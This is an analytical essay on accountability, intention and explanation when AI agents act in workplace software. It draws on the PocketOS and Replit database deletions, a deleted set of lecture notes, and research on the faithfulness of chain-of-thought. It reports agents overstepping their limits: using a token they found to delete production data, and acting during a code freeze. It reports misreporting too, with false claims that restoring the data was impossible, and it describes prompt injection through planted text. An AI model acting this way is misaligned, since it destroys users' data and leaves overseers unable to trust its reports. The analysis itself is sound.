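# Intention, blame and undo when AI agents act in workplace software

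## How workplace software ties actions to people

People in an organisation use workplace software to keep and change shared data. It includes shared documents, issue trackers (which list tasks and faults), mail systems, and databases of customers or suppliers. Because many people can change the same data, these programs record who changed what. AI agents now make changes there too. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions in other software. Agents mostly act through accounts and interfaces designed for people, which makes it harder to tell whether anyone meant an action, who is at fault if it goes wrong, and whether anyone can undo it.

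### What the software records

Suppose someone in a purchasing department corrects a supplier's phone number. She has an account, which is an entry in the company's directory that represents her in the software. She signs in with a credential, a password, key or token that the software uses to determine who is acting and what they may do. When she presses "save", the program runs a permission check, which compares her account with the rules on who may do what to that record. If the check succeeds, the program makes the change and adds an entry to the audit log, a record of who did what and when, kept for others to check later. Many programs also keep a version history, which stores earlier states of the data, each with a time and an account name. A colleague can use it to find the old number.

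In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (2004) describes this arrangement as a guard that stands between requests and their targets. The guard relies on authentication to establish who made a request, and on authorisation to determine who may perform which operations on which object. Auditing records the guard's decisions so that people can later work out what happened and why.

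A log entry contains little information, though. *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, reprints the standard American requirement: an entry must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it. For the phone number, the entry would be "record updated, Tuesday 14:02, supplier database, from this laptop, succeeded, this account". The requirement doesn't include a purpose, so Lampson's "and why" has to come from somewhere else, normally from the person who acted.

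### Four assumptions behind the record

Microsoft, which sells both workplace software and agents that operate it, says that companies built every piece of enterprise software around "a single assumption: that the primary user was a human being". This vendor's slogan is too sweeping, but it is partly true. To identify the person who should answer for a logged action, a reader has to supply four things that the log entry lacks.

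One assumption is that the account holder acted. The US standards institute, NIST, used to make this explicit in its rules for contractors who hold sensitive government data, which required actions to be "uniquely traced to those users, so they can be held accountable". CSF Tools' *03.03.02* shows that sentence beside its replacement, a list much like FedRAMP's, which includes the identity of "individuals, subjects, objects, or entities". Unlike the older wording, the newer wording fits an account that no person is using, though the change may not have been made for that reason.

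The reader also assumes that the account holder meant to take the action. Interfaces help make this assumption true. The software developer Bicking (2014) pointed out in *Collaboration as a Skeuomorphism for Agents* that designers do not expect people to act correctly, so shops have a checkout after the cart, mail programs show a draft, and dangerous operations ask for confirmation. Someone who has clicked through "Delete 12 records?" has at least had the chance to notice a mistake. Bicking adds that interfaces made for other programs (APIs) usually have no such step.

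Workplace software also assumes that someone can ask the account holder why they acted. Answerability means being the one who can properly be asked for the reasons for an action. Company directories track employees as "joiners, movers, leavers", in the phrase of *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026). While employed, a person has a manager, can remember what they did and has something to lose. Having something to lose matters because a record of actions deters only people who would mind being identified in it. Lampson argues that security in the real world depends more on police than on locks, because the risk of punishment keeps most people from trying to break in.

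The least visible assumption is that changes happen at a human pace. A person who edits a shared list by hand changes one row at a time, so colleagues who see the changes can object before there are many of them. Microsoft says that agents work at machine speed and often without a chat window, starting when a new ticket arrives or data refreshes and showing results only when a person needs to review, approve or step in.

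All four assumptions sometimes fail even when no AI agent is involved. Colleagues share passwords, click on the wrong thing, resign, or paste a faulty formula down ten thousand rows. People still rely on the assumptions until they have a reason not to, which is tolerable as long as the exceptions are few enough to look into one at a time.

### What accountability requires

Lampson uses "accountability" to mean "knowing who has had access to information or resources". Scholars of government mean more by the word. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European institutions, defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever is entitled to the explanation. A minister's forum is parliament, and the purchasing employee's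 might be her manager, the company's auditor or, in a serious case, a court.

By this definition, neither the log nor the permission check amounts to accountability. The log gives a forum information to examine, but Bovens holds that transparency is not enough, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by any particular forum. He would class the permission check as control, because it shapes conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain their actions.

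Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some consider reporting, justifying and debating sufficient. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely volunteering information. He uses the word "consequences", which is milder than "sanctions", to include informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, and forums such as ombudsmen, who often cannot impose formal sanctions but can still secure redress.

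### How an agent acts

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, describe a system that takes in instructions, fetches further context from other resources, processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response. In a typical agent this runs as a loop:

1. The agent program sends the language model the user's instruction, together with a list of the tools it can use.
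2. The model produces text that specifies a tool and its inputs. This is a tool call: one request by an agent to another program, such as reading a file, editing a record or sending a message.
3. The agent program sends the request with a credential attached. The receiving software runs its usual permission check and adds its usual log entry.
4. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the model produces either another tool call or a final answer.

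AI agents often connect to workplace software through two standards. The Model Context Protocol is a shared format that models use to find and use outside tools. OAuth lets a service issue a token, a credential that gives a program limited access without the user's password. Handing over limited authority in this way is called delegation. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf, and with whose authority, the agent acts.

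When an agent makes a call on a user's behalf, the software often logs it in the same form as an action by the user, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), though better forms of delegated identity can distinguish the two. Users also cannot always see in advance what an agent will do. Wang and Lu (2025) observe in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* that current agents construct their plans internally, in a form that users find hard to inspect or modify.

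### Haven't bots always done this?

A serious objection to the premise is that software has coped with non-human actors for decades, so perhaps it never depended on a person behind each account, and agents change little. Mail rules have filed messages for decades while their owners slept. Scripts (short programs for a routine job) rename files by the thousand, and integration bots copy tickets from one tracker to another. Many of these run under service accounts, which belong to a program and not to a person. Early in the security literature, Lampson wrote that the party making a request is usually a person but may be a group, a machine or a program. The FedRAMP catalogue requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. NIST, in a post on agent identity, says that many of the challenges "have plagued identity management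 systems for decades".

Much of the objection is right. A script can empty a table without a person performing each step, and faster than anyone can react. Older automation had therefore already broken two of the four assumptions: that the account holder acted in person, and that the work went slowly enough for colleagues to catch mistakes.

When software follows written rules, intention and answerability move from the person at the keyboard to the author of the rule, but they can still be traced. In Bicking's example, a mail server acts on its user's behalf in an entirely formal manner, "correct" or "incorrect", and its rules can be traced to the specific intentions of whoever wrote them. Similarly, a script might delete every supplier without an order in five years, including one whose contract is still running. An investigator can open the script, find the rule and ask its author about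 it. Either the author meant that rule, and it was a bad rule, or the author meant a different one and wrote it down incorrectly.

When an agent acts, it is harder to tell whose decision the action reflects, because the instruction can be open-ended. "Clean up," for example, doesn't specify which records to remove. The employee who types it hasn't set a criterion, and the agent's developer has never seen the list, so the model chooses the criterion during the run.

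The agent also chooses its own steps. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can limit an agent to the access it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Identity systems for programs can establish which program is making a request. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes that as necessary but insufficient once "the caller decides its own actions".

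The text that an agent reads can also steer it. A mail filter that searches for the word "invoice" is unaffected by the rest of the message. A language model receives both the employee's instruction and the contents of a supplier's record as text, so a sentence that somebody has planted in the record can work as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Lampson's list of vulnerabilities already included bad instructions to "good but gullible programs". But acting on ordinary prose is now the program's job, so anyone who can write in a document that the agent will read has a chance of directing it.

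The strength of this reply depends on the agent. One that can only sort tickets into three queues is close to a mail filter. Some older bots also had rules subtle enough to surprise people. Bicking describes one on the discussion site Reddit that removed posts through the same interface as human moderators, who could step in when a valid post did not fit the rules. Booth and colleagues asked the public, as an open question, how AI agents differ from other software agents. Their draft led to a project whose page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on a rolling basis.

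Workplace software relied on a person's intention to determine what each account would do, even when no person operated the account. That person was either the user or the author of a rule. An agent with a loose instruction and broad access undermines this reliance.

### An invented case: the supplier list

In an invented case, an employee in a purchasing department maintains a supplier list in a shared database. Over the years, the list has filled up with duplicates and old entries. The company has given her an agent that works through her account and can access the database, the shared folders and her mail. She types "clean up the supplier list" and goes into a meeting.

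Over the next four minutes the agent merges 40 records, deletes 12, changes the settings of a folder of supplier documents so that people outside the company can open it, and emails three suppliers. It then reports that the list is clean.

She had not asked for any of these actions by name. Most people would expect some merging from her words, and deleting is at least a natural reading of them. Opening the folder is much harder to infer from "clean up". Perhaps the agent opened it so that suppliers could check their own details, or because it followed an instruction in one of the records. The company's logs contain the employee's account name, the times and the successful outcomes, which fit both explanations equally well. At a minute per record, a person would have needed 52 minutes for the merging and deleting alone, long enough for a colleague to see entries disappearing and ask her about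 it.

### Two separate questions

Whether an agent can itself be accountable is a separate question from whether people can stay accountable for what it does. The two are easy to confuse because "accountable" has more than one sense. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company that advertises an "accountable agent" may only be praising the agent for keeping good records and reporting what it did, without specifying who would have to answer to whom.

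Bovens allows organisations as actors in accountability as a mechanism, so an AI agent isn't ruled out just because it is not a human being. If explaining and debating were enough, an agent would meet much of the requirement, since it can produce an explanation whenever someone asks for one. But Bovens's stricter definition also requires that the actor be able to face consequences, and it is far from clear what would count as a consequence for the agent rather than a repair by its owner.

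People could remain accountable even if the agent never can be. But outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the supplier case, the contributors include the employee, the administrator who connected the agent to her mail, the firm that sold the agent, and possibly whoever wrote the text in the record. Their contributions are harder to trace when the agent runs for a long time, because its chain of actions may be difficult to reconstruct afterwards, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns.

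*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes assigning accountability in advance to roles, such as the owner of a system or the authority that approves its use, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. The company could name the head of purchasing as the agent's owner before anyone types an instruction. She would then have to explain the 12 deletions to the auditor, even if she had not known about the run. It is less clear whether she would also deserve blame for them, since she neither chose nor foresaw them.

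## Intentionality: whether an agent acts on purpose

The purchasing employee did not choose the 12 deletions, but the agent may have, depending on what it takes to do something on purpose. A person acts intentionally when they do something for a reason and know that they are doing it. Intentional action is easy to confuse with three other things, and the example of a person removing a supplier's record by hand helps to show the differences.

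If an employee's sleeve catches the delete key and erases a supplier's record, she has only caused the deletion. If she deletes the record because it is a duplicate, she deletes it intentionally. She may know that the supplier will then stop getting the company newsletter, but if she neither wants nor minds this, it is a foreseen side effect. If she never checks whether the supplier has an open contract, when any careful colleague would have, she is negligent about the contract. Negligence often accompanies an intentional act, as it does here.

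### What philosophers require

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional when the question "why?" applies to it, where "why?" means the person's reason and not a mere cause. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* gives the example of a man sketching a robot. He moves the pencil to draw a robot, and he draws the robot to express his enthusiasm for people working with AI. He knows this without watching his hand, and Anscombe called this "practical knowledge". If he answered "I wasn't aware I was doing that", the question would not apply.

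Anscombe also held that an action is intentional only *under a description*. A man sawing a plank may not know that it belongs to Smith. In that case he intentionally saws a plank but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank, even though both descriptions refer to the same act. So answering "was it intentional?" requires first settling which description of the act the question concerns.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson added in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. For Davidson, a reason combines a desire, or some other favourable attitude, with a belief that the action will serve it. A guest who is bored at a party has a reason to leave, but if she leaves because the babysitter rang, boredom doesn't explain her leaving.

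Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as commitments to plans, which makes them different from desires. Someone who intends to delete a record looks for a way to do it, rules out options that conflict with it, and tries again if the first attempt fails. People don't pursue side effects this way. An employee who merely foresees that deleting the record will stop a newsletter won't do anything about it if the newsletter keeps going out.

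Daniel Dennett's account of intentionality is the least demanding. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expecting it to act accordingly. Chess players do this with chess programs. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, and no further hidden fact is needed. At the other extreme, Zhang and Varshney argue that AI systems lack the consciousness needed to give and take reasons with others, so even a convincing explanation from one only simulates reason-giving, and better behaviour would not change that.

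### What everyone else means by "intentionally"

Managers, auditors and customers mostly judge an agent's actions with the everyday concept of intentionality. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe studied this concept in 1997, in experiments described in *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003). Participants first rated how intentional 20 behaviours were. They agreed closely, and giving half of them a definition did not change this. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar) reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, that support both findings.

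Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to do something intentionally. Four conditions came up in the answers, and further experiments added skill:

- **Desire:** the person wants an outcome.
- **Belief:** the person thinks that the action will lead to it.
- **Intention:** the person decides to perform the action.
- **Awareness:** the person knows what they are doing while they do it.
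- **Skill:** the person can bring the action off reliably.

Evidence that people consider skill when judging whether an act was intentional came from stories about luck. In one, a beginner at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try and then misses badly. Of 141 students, 77% agreed that he wanted to hit it, but only 16% said that he hit it intentionally. When he hit it twice in a row, 55% said that the first hit was intentional. In another experiment, 132 students read about a man who flips a coin and gets tails. When he wanted tails and knew what tails stood for, 81% said that he tried to get it, but only 3% said that he got it intentionally. When he had also learned to control the coin, 76% said that he got it intentionally. People thus distinguish intending to do something from doing it intentionally.

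None of the five conditions concerns whether the outcome is good or bad, but Knobe later found that this also affects whether people call an action intentional. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe 2003), 78 people in a Manhattan park read one of two stories. In both, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment, and starts the programme. In one story the programme harms the environment, and 82% of readers said that he harmed it intentionally. In the other it helps the environment, and only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people, used stories about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire. The figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help.

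Across both experiments, readers gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference might explain why readers called the harm intentional more often than the help. Ratings of blame or praise did correlate with judgements of intentionality (0.53), but this doesn't show which influences the other. In *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, Knobe and Burra (2006) describe the puzzle that people seem to apply the word "intention" according to a person's state of mind, but "intentionally" partly according to whether the behaviour was good or bad.

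So when an incident report says an agent "intentionally" deleted something, the word may partly express how bad the deletion was. Knobe's result doesn't apply to every bad outcome, however, because the chairman and the lieutenant in his experiments both knew about the harm before they acted.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small software company, sells a system that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 it had a coding agent at work: Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

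1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It looked for another credential and found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
3. It used the token to send a delete request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The request identified a volume, which is a unit of storage, by its ID.
4. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers relied on, together with its backups.

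The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent why, it wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It added, "you never asked me to delete anything", and cited a standing rule against destructive commands the user has not requested. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after the deletion, so it is limited evidence of what happened beforehand. Abdelwahab supports one part of it in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database".

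Reports differ on what PocketOS lost. When Crane published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the company was running on a three-month-old backup and all later data seemed to be gone. Early coverage repeated this. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* estimated three months of lost data, and The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* reported "significant data gaps". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also records "significant data loss".

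Later reports contradict them. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the recovery took 30 minutes from when the chief executive became involved. TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* gives the time as "within an hour". Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full".

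The later version is more believable because Crane had publicly attacked Railway and had good reason to dispute a false claim of recovery. He confirmed the recovery, although the claim that *all* the data came back is Railway's. Restoring the data could not undo the disruption on Saturday, when rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

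Three months later, Antipov (2026) reported in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had made the same mistake by confusing a production database with a test one. That time the backups saved only part of the data.

### Which deletion did the agent intend?

Anscombe's point about descriptions helps here because people who argue about whether the agent "meant it" may have different acts in mind. The table is based on the agent's later statement, taken at face value, and on the provisional assumption that an agent can act intentionally.

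| Description of the act | Answer to "why?" | Intentional under this description? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending Railway a delete request | To remove a volume | Yes |
| Deleting the volume | To get past the credential mismatch | Yes |
| Running a destructive command that nobody had requested | None that mentions the rule | Unclear: the agent had the rule, but nothing shows that the rule played a part |
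| Deleting the live database | "I didn't know it was that" | No |
| Leaving rental firms without their bookings | "I didn't know that would happen" | No |

Malle and Knobe's conditions give much the same result. If the act is described as "deleting the volume", the incident offers at least a stand-in for each of the five conditions, including skill, since the request worked. If it is described as "deleting the live database", desire and awareness are missing. Most people would call that a mistake, as they would if an employee shredded the wrong box of files. Knobe's side-effect finding doesn't support a harsher verdict, because nobody had warned the agent about the harm as the vice-president warned the chairman. The agent's failure to check looks much more like negligence.

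Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can act intentionally. Davidson would ask whether the reason the agent stated caused the request, which its statement can't establish. In Bratman's terms, the agent behaved as if it had a plan, since it met an obstacle, searched for a means and used one. Yet a planner that had accepted the rule against destructive commands should have ruled out deletion. To test Bratman's account, an engineer could rerun the task many times in a sealed copy of the system where the delete request fails. If the agent kept looking for other ways to delete the volume, that would be evidence that it was committed to deleting it. If it moved on to something else, the original request would look more like an isolated output.

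Dennett would ask how well one can predict the agent by treating it as rational. Someone who knew its task would have correctly expected it to try to get past the mismatch, but someone who also knew the rule would have wrongly expected it to stop and ask. Within a few lines, Abdelwahab says the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and calls it "a next word predictor machine". Dennett would see no contradiction, since a chess program is also just arithmetic and people still beat it by thinking about what it wants.

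### Does the user own whatever the agent does?

Many people find all this beside the point. For them the agent is a tool, and whatever it does is simply something that its user does. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Only something that has intentions can act intentionally.
2. An AI agent has no intentions.
3. So the agent did not intentionally delete anything. It was a tool.
4. Whatever a tool does is an act of the person using it.
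5. So the deletion was the user's act, and only the user's.

The American law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) support Premise 2 in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, where they write that current agents "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They offer little argument for this, and the phrase "in the way that humans do" leaves open whether agents have intentions of another kind. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed their own strategies. A follower of Bratman or Dennett could count that as enough for intention.

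Even if premise 2 is true, premise 4 is doubtful. It works for a hammer, because the person holding it directs each blow and can answer "why?" about it. PocketOS had asked for a routine task in staging. The question "why did you delete your live database?" fails for Crane in the way Anscombe described, because he didn't know it was happening. He can't answer "why?" about the smaller act of deleting the volume either, since he hadn't asked for that or known about it. Zhang and Varshney give a smaller example of the same problem, in which a man uses an AI tool to shade part of a drawing. Asked why he shaded it that way, he can only reply that this is how the AI rendered it.

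A defender of premise 4 can answer that people often intend things without knowing the details. The purchasing employee who typed "clean up the supplier list" arguably intended whatever an ordinary clean-up involves. That seems right for the merging and perhaps for some of the deletions, but not for opening the folder to outsiders. The claim is even weaker for the PocketOS deletion, because a standing rule prohibited destructive commands unless someone requested them.

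Critics of Crane said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The critics may be right that PocketOS was careless, but leaving a powerful token where an agent can find it is a different act from deleting a database, just as leaving a door unlocked is different from burglary.

The argument also overlooks the possibility that nobody made the deletion intentionally. Workplaces rarely have to consider this, because when one person delegates a task to another, somebody usually knows the reason for each step. In Zhang and Varshney's example of a ship's crew, a sailor hauling a rope may not know why he is doing it, but he can refer the question to the captain, who does. If the purchasing employee had asked a colleague to clean up the list, she could likewise refer an auditor to the colleague.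 If Zhang and Varshney are right about AI, referring the auditor to the agent would not lead to anyone who knows the reason. The deletion could then be treated as the user's for legal or managerial purposes, but this would require a rule, because it would not follow from anything she intended.

### Judging conduct without finding an intention

Ayres and Balkin propose such rules. They worry that where liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using a machine that has no intentions. They borrow two methods that courts already use when they can't directly know what a person intended, or when an organisation has no single mind to examine.

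A court can ascribe an intention by treating people who knew a result was substantially certain as if they had wanted it, whatever they really wanted. Ayres and Balkin would similarly presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. A court can instead apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and ignores what the actor was thinking. The standard can be stricter than reasonableness, as it is for trustees and others who must put a client's interests first.

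Ayres and Balkin would apply the standard to the people and companies that design, maintain and use AI programs, because they don't regard the program itself as the responsible party. They add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Applied to PocketOS, the standard would raise two questions that don't require a theory of the agent's mind: whether a reasonable company leaves such a token within an agent's reach, and whether a reasonable host deletes a volume immediately when its own dashboard allows 48 hours to undo the same action.

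An objective standard sometimes demands more of an AI developer than of a person doing the same thing. In American law, a writer who defames a public figure through carelessness is not liable, because the victim must prove that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin would hold the designer of a language model liable for negligence. They argue that the lenient rule exists so that fear of liability doesn't stop people from speaking, and that a program has no such fear. This argument is persuasive about the program, but less so about a small developer who might withdraw a useful product.

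The ascribed intention is harder to apply. Losing live data is a foreseeable result of deleting volumes with an unfamiliar token, so a court might presume that the agent intended to delete the live database. None of the accounts above would call the act intentional under that description. Ayres and Balkin could fairly answer that the presumption is meant to allocate risk, not to describe the agent's psychology. Anyone who reads "intended" in such a judgment should take it in that sense.

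Gervais and Nay propose a set of factors for deciding when AI conduct should count as intentional for a particular legal rule, without making the AI a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they separate an entity's legal status from the attribution of its conduct, so that courts could attribute an agent's behaviour to a developer or user while the agent has no rights or standing. Under their approach, courts would consider evidence about the agent's goals, which Ayres and Balkin mostly do without.

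### What software could record

Software can't settle which of these accounts is right, but it could preserve evidence needed to apply each of them. A standard log entry for the PocketOS deletion would contain the time, the token, the volume's ID and the outcome, and three more items would help.

The first is the instruction, word for word, with any standing rules and the name of the person who gave it. Another is its scope, meaning the environments, records and kinds of operation that the task covers, in a form that a program can check. The last is the agent's stated plan, which the software would collect before each risky request. It would include what the agent is about to change, why, and what it expects to happen. A plan written beforehand can't have been made up to fit the outcome, although it might still not be what drives the agent's choice.

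The receiving software could then add its own description of the target. In the PocketOS case, the plan would presumably have read "delete a staging volume to clear a credential mismatch", while Railway's records would have listed the same volume as holding production data. A person or a simple automatic check could have detected the conflict before the deletion. Railway already had part of this process. Abdelwahab describes a feature that collects changes and lets the user review them before any take effect, but the agent's request went to an older interface without that step.

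In the supplier case, a stated plan might show whether the agent opened the folder for the suppliers' convenience or because it was following an instruction in one of the records. The scope would be harder to set, because someone would have to go through the list and decide, and the employee typed two vague words to avoid doing that.

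## Explanation: what an agent's account of its action is worth

An investigator who has no plan from before the act can still ask the agent why it acted, and the agent will nearly always answer. How much the answer is worth depends partly on what the question means. "Why did the agent open the supplier folder to outsiders?" can be about the cause, meaning whatever in the system led to the request. The cause might be a sentence planted in a supplier's record, without which the model would have left the folder alone. The question can also be about a justification, a consideration that would make the act reasonable, such as letting suppliers check their own details. In either case, the investigator gets the agent's account, which is the text it produces when asked.

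All three can differ. The agent might write that it wanted suppliers to check their details, which is a decent justification, even though the planted sentence caused the request. For Davidson, such an account would not explain the request. Researchers call an account faithful if it reflects what caused the act, and merely plausible if it only sounds right.

### How an agent produces its account

When a user asks an agent about something it did earlier, roughly this happens:

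1. The agent program has kept a running text of the session, with the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. If the text has grown too long, the program has cut or summarised the older parts.
2. The program adds the user's question to the end.
3. It sends the text to the model, which writes a reply piece by piece. Each piece is one that training has made likely after everything that precedes it.
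4. The program shows the reply to the user.

When someone asks an agent why it acted, the program has no stored reason to look up. The model processes the earlier text again, which repeats much of the computation that preceded the act, so its reply may draw on some of what led to the act. But the reply can equally draw on the explanations and apologies in the model's training text. If the program has cut the relevant part of the session, the model can still make up a fluent explanation.

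The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also notes that a model's output varies from run to run, so a single explanation shouldn't be treated as definitive. An investigator could put the same question to ten copies of the session. If the answers conflict, at least some of them are wrong, but even answers that agree could all be wrong in the same way.

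### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns data to an earlier saved state. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases, that restoring the data was impossible in this case, and that it had destroyed every version. He later wrote that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, however, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis credits the recovery to the product's saved "checkpoints", which fits Lemkin's post better. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start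 documentation described a rollback that included database changes.

When Lemkin pressed it, the agent also produced a confession, which Tom's Hardware quotes. Its claims differ a great deal in how far anyone could check them:

| Claim in the agent's account | What could check it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| It ran database commands without permission | The code freeze and the commands | Supported; Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
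| It destroyed all production data | The database and the checkpoints | True of the live copy, but the data was recoverable |
| Restoring the data was impossible | Trying the rollback | False |
| It "panicked" | Nothing outside the agent's own text | Unsupported |

The false claim about restoring was potentially the most harmful, since a user who believes it has no reason to try. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had apparently "lied" and tried to cover up what it did, but the published evidence doesn't establish that the agent believed its statement was false, as a lie requires. Lemkin thought that the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know about the option. Purvis said that it "hallucinated", and that Replit fixed the problem by making the agent search the documentation, which is a remedy for a lack of knowledge. If the session's record had shown the agent opening the rollback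 page just before it denied that rollback existed, concealment would be a much better explanation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Fortune lists the company's other changes, none of which relies on the agent describing itself more accurately: automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

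### "My own carelessness"

A later agent gave a much more useful report of a deletion it had made. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, published on 6 November 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago.

NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that Baude asked the agent to update the page numbers in an old set of notes and went to lunch. When he came back, the agent had listed the files it had deleted "by accident", warned that they were still missing, and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, a file storage service. Baude replied "WTF". The agent wrote that he was right to be angry. It added, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version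 history.

Baude could check the first message, and the remedy it suggested worked. The apology added a claim about the cause. "By accident" means only that the agent hadn't meant to delete those files, while "carelessness" means that it should have taken more care. In NDTV's account, only Baude's anger came between the two messages, so the new wording is better evidence of how the model answers angry people than of why the files disappeared.

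Models apologise more when users disagree more strongly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) finds explicit apologies in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. The models kept their original claim in 58.7% of replies with an apology and 68.1% of those without one. The paper concludes that an apology mostly serves to repair the social situation and is a poor sign that the model has changed its answer.

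Detailed self-criticism isn't much better. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models misjudged the age of writers and then explained their errors. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

The word "carelessness" alone doesn't give Baude anything to check or help him decide what to change, but it could refer to a specific mistake that he could check for. For instance, the agent might have sent a delete command that matched more filenames than it expected, without listing the matches first. Baude could see this in the command, and he would then know whether to change his instruction or the agent's access.

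An employee's apology also carries a promise to act differently, because she will remember the episode. A conversation doesn't change the model's learned parameters, so an agent's promise lasts only as long as the text stays in the session or in a note the program saves. Apologies may still help keep users' trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites earlier work in which robots that accepted responsibility kept that trust better than robots that blamed something else. Its own participants were harder to satisfy, and many wanted to know who or what within the system was responsible.

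### Testing written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in a text that researchers call a chain of thought. It looks more trustworthy than a confession because the model writes it before anyone knows the outcome. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it shows what drove the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the test and repeats it on other models:

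1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researcher asks the question again with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. The researcher checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, so a reader would usually have missed the hint's influence.

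Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Across 10,276 switched answers, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. These percentages depend heavily on how the test is run, so they don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier figure, and Young suggests more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement as reasons. A second automatic method gave 82.6% overall for the same cases.

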